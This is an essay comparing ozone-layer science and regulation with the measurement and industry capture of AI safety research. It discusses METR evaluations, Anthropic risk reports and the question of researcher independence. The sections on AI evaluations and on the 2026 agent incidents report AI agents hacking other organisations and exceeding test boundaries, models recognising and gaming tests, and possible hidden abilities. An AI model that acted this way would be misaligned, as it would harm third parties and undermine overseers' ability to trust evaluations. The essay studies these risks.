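The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, since the late 1950s. The October average stayed near 300 Dobson units until the early 1970s and had fallen to about 200 by 1984. A well-kept Dobson instrument is accurate to within a few percent, so a fall of a third was far outside its error. Farman's group at the Survey had also replaced the instrument in 1982, and the readings stayed low. Their 1985 paper plotted the October figures beside the rising concentration of CFCs in southern air, which suggested a cause but did not prove it.

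NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been mapping ozone since late 1978 and had passed over the hole every spring. Its software flagged any reading below 180 units as a probable error, because nobody had ever seen a true value so low. The software kept the flagged readings, although in the popular version of the story it threw them away. In 1984 NASA scientists noticed a cluster of them over Antarctica from the previous October. They checked these against a ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units, and that made the satellite look wrong. The station's figures later turned out to be wrong instead. The group was still preparing to present its data when Farman's paper appeared. It then reexamined the satellite record and in 1986 published maps showing that the loss extended across an area the size of the continent.

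The satellite's measurements also had errors. A plate that its instruments used to view the sun darkened over the years, which made global ozone seem to fall faster than it did. The Trends Panel corrected for this by comparing the satellite's readings with those from Dobson instruments on the ground. The ground instruments had revealed the hole and the satellite had shown its extent, and scientists could use each to find errors in the other.

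Even with good instruments, the danger of CFCs was not obvious. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* recounts that James Lovelock, who designed the equipment that detected CFCs in the air, found evidence of them in the stratosphere but assumed they were inert. He had the measurement but no theory of harm, while AI safety researchers are closer to having a theory without the measurement.

### Comparing one chemical with another

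The ozone column responds slowly to policy because CFCs last for decades. A minister who signed the Montreal Protocol could not expect to see the hole close during their political career. Regulators needed a measure that would change sooner, so they tracked the chemicals. According to Haas, American negotiators proposed in February 1987 to define a country's consumption as its production plus imports, minus exports and whatever it destroyed. Customs offices and factories already had most of those figures.

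Negotiators also had to compare chemicals with one another. CFCs differ in how long they last and how much chlorine they carry, and halons, which people used in fire extinguishers, carry bromine, which destroys ozone even more efficiently. The ozone depletion potential (ODP) of a chemical puts them all on one scale:

ODP of x = eventual ozone loss from 1 kg of x ÷ eventual ozone loss from 1 kg of CFC-11

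A chemical's ozone depletion potential (ODP) is the amount of ozone a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11, so CFC-11 has an ODP of 1. The Montreal Protocol assigned 0.8 to CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics, and 10 to halon-1301. Each country multiplies its tonnes of each chemical by that chemical's ODP and adds the results within a group of chemicals. A country that used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, which also has an ODP of 1, and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 had a total of 1,400. The treaty's 50 percent cut required it to reduce that total to 700, with any mix of chemicals in the group.

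These ozone depletion potential (ODP) values came from the same kind of models whose forecasts of total ozone loss had varied widely. But an ODP is a ratio, and an error in a reaction rate tends to shift its numerator and denominator in the same direction, so the ratio changes much less than the forecast does. Negotiators could agree that a kilogram of halon-1301 would destroy about ten times as much ozone as a kilogram of CFC-11, even though nobody knew exactly how much either would destroy. The ODP counts eventual loss, so it understates what a short-lived chemical does in its first years.

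Outsiders could check whether countries kept their promises, because ozone-depleting gases mix into air that anyone can sample. In 2018 American scientists reported that CFC-11 in the atmosphere was declining more slowly than it would have if production had stopped. Other researchers later traced much of the excess CFC-11 to eastern China.

The nearest thing in AI to an ozone depletion potential (ODP) is the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is easy to state and fairly easy to audit, but computation is only loosely related to harm, and the relationship keeps changing. A kilogram of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever makes it, whereas developers keep getting more capable models from the same amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues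 note that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, which a threshold on training can miss.

### What AI evaluations measure

Measurements of AI itself cover what models can do, how they behave in tests, and what goes wrong in use. Each kind of measurement bears on a different step in the argument that humans could lose control of AI.

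Ability is the easiest part of the hazard to measure. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier AI models, publishes the best-known series of measurements. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) asked how much error in these task times METR leaves out. METR treats the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as exact, although some tasks had few attempts and METR had to estimate the time for tasks where no one succeeded.

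ErnestScribbler found that the estimated rate of progress was robust, with the doubling time changing by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, but only METR has the data to check.

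So the trend in AI ability is better known than the level, much as the ozone depletion potential of each chemical was better known than the total ozone loss. Negotiators over CFCs could work with ratios, but a government that wants to act when AI reaches a certain ability needs the level, which has become harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they grew. A test that a model always passes can't show how much the model has improved, and experts may need to spend days on each task to set the standard for a harder test.

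Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not show how the model tends to use it. In September 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company (METR, 2026). METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning how closely its aims match what its developers intended.

Behavioural tests are meant to fill that gap, and some of them produce rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21 percent), the model went beyond the challenge in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With so few runs, the true rate in that test could plausibly be anywhere from about 11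 to 35 percent. AISI could state its finding about as precisely as a laboratory scientist would.

But the figure applies to one challenge, with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off, and nobody knows how to convert it into a rate for ordinary use. Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised the test. The test scores look the same either way, but the two explanations have opposite implications for safety.

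AI models may behave differently when they are being tested. Atmospheric scientists never had this problem, because ozone absorbs the same light whether or not anyone is measuring it. Models also exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than they used to, and Bengio and colleagues warn that testers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before a model's release. Developers can make tests less reliable without meaning to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a model does well on a test of alignment, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught it to do well on such tests. If a regulator demanded higher scores, they would probably rise whether or not the risk fell.

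### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose a company runs 3,000 tests that fairly represent how people use its model, and the model passes them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

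The company can therefore rule out failure rates much above 1 in 1,000, but not lower ones. If people use the model a million times a day, it could still fail 1,000 times a day. In general, n clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/n, so the company would need about three million to lower the limit to one failure a day. A million uses a day is a modest assumption, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that 700 million or more people use leading AI systems every week.

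The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 300 of the 3,000 tests provide information about ordinary use, and the limit rises to about 1 in 100, or 10,000 failures a day. If it recognises every test, the result sets no limit. The company may not know how many tests the model recognises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

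Most of those failures would be trivial, but a failure rate can count a botched spreadsheet the same as an attempt to disable monitoring. To estimate the chance of catastrophe from that rate, researchers would need to know what share of failures are dangerous, how often those occur where the model has enough access to do serious damage, and how often people fail to stop them. Nobody has measured these. The catastrophe has never happened, so there is no frequency to measure.

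Engineers face a similar problem with nuclear power stations. They can't test thousands of reactors to find out how often they melt down, so they measure how often pumps and valves fail and calculate how those failures might combine. This works reasonably well because engineers know how the parts fit together and can account for many of the ways parts fail at the same time. But every copy of an AI model has the same faults, so a second copy that checks the first one's work may miss its mistakes.

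### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's August report bases its argument about its own models on eight claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide, and another is that there is very unlikely to be severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Misalignment here means that a model has aims or habits its developers did not intend. Many of the claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", which a reader cannot multiply together or give a margin of error. From these claims, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report.

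In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess in October was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do the damage, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If they are right, there will be less reason to think the risk is low as the models become more capable.

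The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's second assessment, in November, concerned the speed of AI development. If AI helps to build better AI, each generation may arrive sooner, leaving less time to test it or to legislate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount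 and the use of AI. Their main numerical evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of METR's estimate | Rate of improvement compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
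| Anthropic's index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty moved the answer further, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the speed-up in their personal work at about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and overall progress can speed up by less because people still have to wait for training runs to finish.

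This work is thorough by the standards of the field, and METR was open about the error, but nobody else can repeat it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

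The stated reason may be a good one, because details of how one company makes faster progress could help its rivals do the same. Full publication might therefore increase the hazard METR was trying to measure. Farman, by contrast, could publish every October ozone reading from Halley Bay without helping anyone make more CFCs.

Still, the gap between the public and private versions of the August report shows what outsiders can miss. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, the company added that it might plausibly have exceeded two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low,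 but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because the survey evidence was weak.

Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation in August, thinks it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove. In Cotra's view, the field first needs far more concrete evidence, published in enough detail that other scientists can draw their own conclusions. The ozone scientists had reached that stage by the time of the Trends Panel. In AI, most of the people who have seen the best evidence have agreed not to publish it.

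### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 companies disclosed a series of cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, did damage outside their assigned tests or jobs. In the largest case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that independent investigators estimated that about 700 agents took part. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

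By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The direct effects were minor, according to Information Age, but the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without permission, as well as the nine runs in AISI's test.

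The obvious comparison for the AI agent incidents is the ozone hole. Both came as a shock and showed that something people had been debating as a future risk had already happened. The incidents reached politicians quickly, and by the end of September METR's president was testifying about them before a US Senate subcommittee (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

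The incidents did little harm, but that does not rule out comparing them with the ozone hole, which had hurt hardly anyone by 1985 because it lay over a continent with almost no inhabitants. The hole alarmed people because it was far larger than anything in the previous record, and because an existing theory connected it to harm elsewhere.

There is a theory of why the AI incidents happen, but no record of them like the one for ozone. Nobody kept a comparable count for 2024 or 2025, so 19 cases from one company could mean that agents have become more dangerous, that people use many more of them, or that companies have started to look for incidents and disclose them. Even the rate at a single company depends on which transcripts it counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search through roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations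 in which the models might have reached the internet. That search found three cases, or about one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe. Four cases in 481 million is about one in 120 million. This rate is some 2,500 times lower than the first, mostly because the second search included many transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely.

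Like the flagged satellite readings, the fourth case was in data that had already been collected. It dated from January, but the first search missed the set of transcripts that contained it, and Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR. In the Hugging Face case, investigators used AI models to help read some 1,300 very long transcripts, but the models repeatedly left out evidence and made overconfident errors. Major findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data. NASA could compare its satellite with instruments that others owned and ran, whereas outsiders checking an AI incident usually have to ask the company for its logs.

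There is also less agreement about what the incidents are evidence of. All four of Anthropic's cases happened in evaluations built by one partner, after a set-up mistake connected the models to the open internet although they had been told they were in a simulation. The company wrote to the US Congress that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both causes may have contributed, since the mistake gave the models an opportunity and something in the models led them to use it. In 1987 scientists could decide between rival explanations by sending aircraft into the ozone hole. AI researchers would have to run the models again under varied conditions, and the models might recognise that they were being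 tested.

The ozone hole also came back every spring, so anyone who doubted the 1984 figures could wait for the next October's measurements. AI incidents do not repeat like this, partly because responsible people work to prevent it. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its hacking tests. This is plainly right, but it means nobody is likely to repeat those 43 runs with the next model under the same conditions.

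## Working for the industry that would be regulated

AI companies hold the logs that outsiders ask for and employ many of the people best able to read them. The ozone network seems clearly different in this respect, since none of its members on the UCLouvain chart worked for a company that made CFCs. But a list of employers isn't enough to show that advice is biased. CFC makers paid for a good deal of ozone research, and some employees of AI companies say in public that their industry's product could kill everyone.

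### Capture and the ties that resemble it

Capture occurs when advice or regulation shifts towards the interests of those it should constrain. The idea is best known from economics, where George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas used the word in almost the opposite sense, to describe the ozone experts' hold on "decision-making channels".

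Experts can work for a company, take its funding or depend on it for data without being captured by it, and each of these ties can exist without the others. An employee can give advice that costs the employer money. A university chemist can take a company's grant and then publish a result the company dislikes. An outside evaluator can depend on a company for data and still criticise it, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

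An adviser can share a company's outlook without having any formal tie to it. For example, a professor may have trained many of the company's researchers and agree with them that someone will build superhuman AI whatever governments do. Even with no payment to declare, such a professor will dismiss as unrealistic some policies that someone outside the field would take seriously.

Proving capture would require showing that the same experts would have given different advice without their industry ties, which nobody can observe directly. The next best evidence comes from comparing experts with and without such ties, and from what people say after they leave their industry jobs.

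### Who paid for ozone research

In July 1972, two years before Rowland and Molina published their warning, DuPont invited CFC makers from around the world to a seminar on the ecology of fluorocarbons. DuPont wrote in the invitation that nearly a billion pounds of the gases escaped into the air each year and that it would be prudent to investigate the effects. Fifteen companies sent representatives and agreed to fund research through the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body.

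Block, Magid and Ward (1985), in *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere*, set out what the programme had spent or committed by June 1985:

| Type of work | Industry funding |
|---|---|
| Measurements in the atmosphere | $5.39 million |
| Computer models and other projects | $4.05 million |
| Where the gases come from and what removes them | $2.78 million |
| Speeds and products of chemical reactions | $2.27 million |
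| Laboratory work to prepare for measurements | $1.99 million |
| Consultants | $0.45 million |

The total came to $16.9 million, or $18.3 million including administrative costs. A panel with one voting member from each supporting company directed the money and had reviewed about 580 proposals. Recipients included chemists at the University of California at Riverside, the University of Colorado and the University of Wuppertal in West Germany. According to Block and colleagues, the panel mostly chose topics that the National Academy of Sciences had recommended.

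The researchers could evidently publish, because the list of refereed papers and selected reports from the programme takes up about 27 pages. But we can't tell from the list whether anyone withheld a result. A sponsor can also shape a field by choosing which proposals to fund, without interfering with any papers.

Even sound research could serve the industry's purposes. In 1985 the industry said that the ozone theory deserved serious concern, that only convincing measurements could settle the matter, and that there was time to make them "without significant risk to the health and welfare of the population". A sponsor that takes this position benefits whenever a study calls for more research.

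The programme did produce evidence against CFCs. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Recent Research Results and Future Directions* (1986) reported that ozone had fallen by 0.32 percent (±0.17) a year from 1970 to 1981 between 38 and 43 kilometres up, where scientists expected the clearest losses.

The same document is harder to judge on total ozone. One of the two university teams whose work it described found that ozone fell by 1.10 percent a decade from 1970 to 1983, with a margin of error of 0.94, which is barely statistically significant. With 1984 added, the fall was 0.70 percent and the margin 0.82, which is not significant. The association concluded from the longer series that neither team had found a significant change, and suggested that a volcanic eruption and an unusually warm Pacific had distorted the figures. Using the latest data is normal practice, so an honest summary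 could have read the same as one slanted to suit the industry.

One of the industry's grants paid for an early project in which the chemist J. W. Birks, then at the University of Illinois, tested whether chlorine nitrate reacts with hydrogen chloride on a surface coated with sulphuric acid. He found the reaction too slow to matter in the stratosphere. The same reaction, on the particles of polar clouds, later turned out to be central to the ozone hole. Birks's result suited the CFC makers, but he obtained it before anyone knew about the hole.

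CFC makers also took part in the official assessments. According to a UN Environment Programme record, their trade association attended a meeting of the programme's ozone committee in Paris in November 1979, alongside eleven governments. In 1981 the association gave the committee its own reading of the science, *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory*, which reported slight increases in total ozone. The association also compiled production figures for the two main CFCs, which anyone forecasting ozone loss needed. Mack McFarland was DuPont's principal science adviser on CFCs.

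Still, the scientists who raised the alarm did not depend on the industry. Rowland had taken the idea to the Atomic Energy Commission, and *UC Irvine research saved life on Earth as we know it* (Busiek, 2025) lists the discovery among those that came out of federal research funding. Lubkin, a senior editor of Physics Today, wrote in 1975 that more than a dozen groups had already made estimates. A chemist the industry panel turned down could apply to a government agency, and anyone who doubted the production figures could sample the air. The CFC makers helped pay for seven automatic Dobson stations, but public bodies owned the instruments that found and mapped the ozone hole.

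### Who employs AI safety researchers

There is no official count of AI safety researchers. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (March 2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, or 3.4 percent of a workforce of more than 11,000. OpenAI had around 200 of them and xAI had two or three.

A stricter count, limited to organisations and teams that focus on technical AI safety, gives about 620 people worldwide in 2025. About 90 of them, or 15 percent, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. The largest employer was the UK's AI Security Institute, with about 50. Using Olson's figure for the companies instead raises their share to roughly 40 percent. The figures probably differ because they define safety researchers differently, since someone who stops a chatbot from giving bomb-making advice may count as a safety researcher or as product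 staff. Both counts miss academics who study the subject without calling it AI safety.

Fortune (2025) reported that demand for leading AI researchers far exceeded supply, and that Google DeepMind was said to be holding some of them to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months. Researchers who can easily find another well-paid job have less reason to fear their employer, but many of the best offers come from other frontier companies. Jan Leike, for example, left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that it favoured "shiny products" over safety, and joined Anthropic.

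Shares can tie people to a company more tightly than salaries do. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had told departing staff to sign an exit agreement within sixty days or lose stock units they had already earned. It could also keep former staff out of the only sales where they could turn the units into cash. OpenAI withdrew the terms after an outcry over their non-disparagement clauses. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* covered the outcry at the time. Even without such a clause, people whose savings are mostly in company shares lose money if their own warning lowers the share price.

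Employees of AI companies are still bound by confidentiality agreements. In 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that such agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* remarked that the signatories offered few details. This could be because the agreements worked or because there was little to tell.

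Researchers outside the companies also depend on funders. *Signal Map*, a directory of the field, lists the Center for AI Safety as dependent on grants from Open Philanthropy and other donors. Such a donor has no AI model to sell, but one that funds many groups can still influence what they study. Governments have begun to offer an alternative. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) reports that Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million in October 2026 to LawZero, a non-profit that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal. Without adjusting for inflation, that is more than ten times what the CFC makers' programme had spent or committed by 1985.

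### The argument for capture

The argument that the companies have captured AI safety advice, or soon will, has three premises:

1. Researchers who depend on a company moderate what they study or say.
2. Many AI safety researchers depend on a company.
3. Governments rely on those researchers for advice.

If all three conditions hold, the advice favours the companies. This misleads a government only if the government cannot correct for it. A minister who knows that an adviser works for Anthropic can discount the advice, provided someone else has seen the same evidence.

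The first premise is wrong if it means that employees play down the danger. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Coxon had worked on pretraining, in which a model absorbs vast quantities of data, rather than on safety. But AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic and had not resigned, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for ensuring that AI more capable than humans would obey its creators.

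Hubinger added that Anthropic was "trying its best" and that current models posed a low risk. This may well be right, and METR's best guess about the July models was similar. But if employment influences what people say, it is more likely to affect their judgment of their own company than their estimate of the general danger. High estimates of that danger do little harm to an AI company, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have themselves said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

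In an interview with Time that Bengio quotes, Coxon said colleagues stay because of an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to do their own part of it safely. Fear played little part in Coxon's explanation. If Coxon is right, a shared outlook does more than contracts to keep people compliant.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argued that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that politicians would not restrain an industry whose most advanced work they could not see. Benton did not complain of being silenced, but wanted companies to report incidents and near-misses under stricter rules and to submit to independent assessment.

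David Robinson's case comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and resigned after three and a half years. Simon's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) reports that he then wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and told NPR that OpenAI's culture was broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

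Nothing public suggests that Robinson softened any of the twelve reports, and a report on one model is not the natural place to judge the whole company. But an official who had read all twelve would probably not have guessed what Robinson, who was in charge of them, thought of the company.

Researchers who work with AI companies can still criticise them publicly. On 28 September, Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI published a paper with co-authors including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. The next day Chan told reporters, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

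The second premise is doubtful if it refers only to employment, because most AI safety researchers probably work outside the industry. It is much stronger if it includes dependence on the industry's data. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI gave two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). A letter to OpenAI from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that the company dictated the terms and released data on only one week of the operation. Even an independently funded evaluator may have to leave a question unstudied if it can't get more data.

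Governments listen to independent researchers, but they also hear from the companies directly. When the UN Security Council met over the AI incidents, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all spoke. Bengio thought the three speeches were very similar. Governments can also demand evidence that no adviser is free to hand over. In the same week as the OpenAI dismissals, California's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

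Industry can also capture regulation more directly, even if no researcher holds back. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027 at the latest. If governments then adopt those standards, the industry will have written its own rules, much as Stigler described. The standards might still be good, and better than what a legislature would produce alone, but officials would need independent experts to confirm that.

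### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact for it.

Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and later described a pattern of misconduct without giving details. In a statement quoted in AFP's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026), the company said its inquiry had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

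Each of the three gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said she was told she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her this access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's latest model to the press and said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

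Parts of both accounts could be true. Someone doing honest safety work can break a real confidentiality rule, and a company can be quicker to enforce that rule against staff it finds inconvenient. Outsiders cannot tell what happened because OpenAI holds most of the records that would settle it.

The law gives little protection to researchers who talk to outside experts. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, has said publicly that California protects employees who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Nolan quotes him as adding that it probably shouldn't protect the second group. A researcher with worrying evidence therefore runs a greater risk by taking it to an outside group such as METR than by taking it to a state official, who may not understand it.

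OpenAI's motive matters less to the capture argument than the effect on colleagues. The letter claims that current employees are afraid to speak. Its writers are hardly neutral, but employees who hear that someone lost a job over contact with METR, and can't find out what that person did wrong, have good reason to tell METR less. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Those contracts could give assessors more formal access, but they could still have fewer of the informal conversations that help them learn where to look.

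### Staying or leaving

A week after news of the dismissals, Bengio called on researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He writes that he spent years telling himself the risks were remote so that he could keep doing work he loved, and he asks people inside the companies to consider whether they are doing the same. He thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of releasing the next model. He also doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. He is open about recruiting the researchers for non-profits such as LawZero.

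Resigning publicly can influence politics in a way that quiet work inside a company does not. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's resignation, which grew when company leaders called for a slowdown. That effect may fade if resignations become routine. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers who built safeguards had already quit OpenAI and Anthropic publicly within about a week in February.

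The best case for staying starts from a point Bengio concedes, that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. They can test a model before anyone outside sees it, and they sometimes have a say in whether the company releases it. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. No outside researcher could have stopped that release. Staff can also pressure management together. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers at the frontier companies doing so.

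Resignations meant to resist capture could bring it about by removing the most worried researchers. Suppose five researchers at a company put the chance of disaster at 1, 5, 10, 30 and 50 percent, an average of about 19 percent. If the two most worried resign, the average among the rest falls to about 5 percent, though nobody has changed their mind. Officials who consult the company's experts will then hear more reassuring advice, and the people deciding on the next release will be the ones least inclined to object.

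But insiders keep their influence only as long as management lets them. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president in July, when its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Influence over releases also doesn't prevent harm by models that haven't been released yet, such as those that hacked Hugging Face. And one careful company may not change the others. In a letter to former colleagues, the former Anthropic researcher Shaya Zarkesh doubted that the company's example would move its rivals without trust and cooperation between them, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*.

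Whether a safety researcher should stay at an AI company probably depends on the job. Someone who can block a dangerous release gives up an important power by leaving, while a researcher who could work just as well at a university loses little except money. Benton's move to METR is a compromise, since its staff see some of a company's internal evidence without working for it.

### If DuPont had employed Rowland and Molina

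If Rowland and Molina had worked for DuPont in 1974, and DuPont had also owned every instrument in the world that could measure ozone, they could still have worked out their theory, which rested mostly on known chemistry. The company might have treated them well, since it had called for research on CFCs before anyone claimed the gases were harmful. Its managers would probably have said, as the industry did, that the idea was serious and there was time to check it.

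If the ozone scientists had worked for DuPont, which made CFCs, the low readings from Halley Bay would have gone to a DuPont office. Careful scientists would have suspected the instrument first. With nobody else able to publish a separate record, DuPont could have kept checking for years in good faith, while ministers heard that nobody had confirmed any ozone loss.

If Rowland and Molina had worked for DuPont, their courage would not have helped much. They would have needed permission to publish the company's readings. They could have resigned and kept arguing for their theory, but they would have lost access to the readings, and DuPont could have said truthfully that its critics had no data.

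DuPont would have done more damage by controlling the instruments that measured ozone than by employing Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, the chemists who warned that CFCs would deplete it. If DuPont had employed the two chemists but public bodies had kept the instruments, the British Antarctic Survey would still have found the ozone hole in 1985, and chemists elsewhere could have worked out the cause, perhaps a few years late. If the chemists had been independent but DuPont had controlled the instruments, their warning would have remained a theory, and negotiators in 1987 would have had no observed hole to cite.

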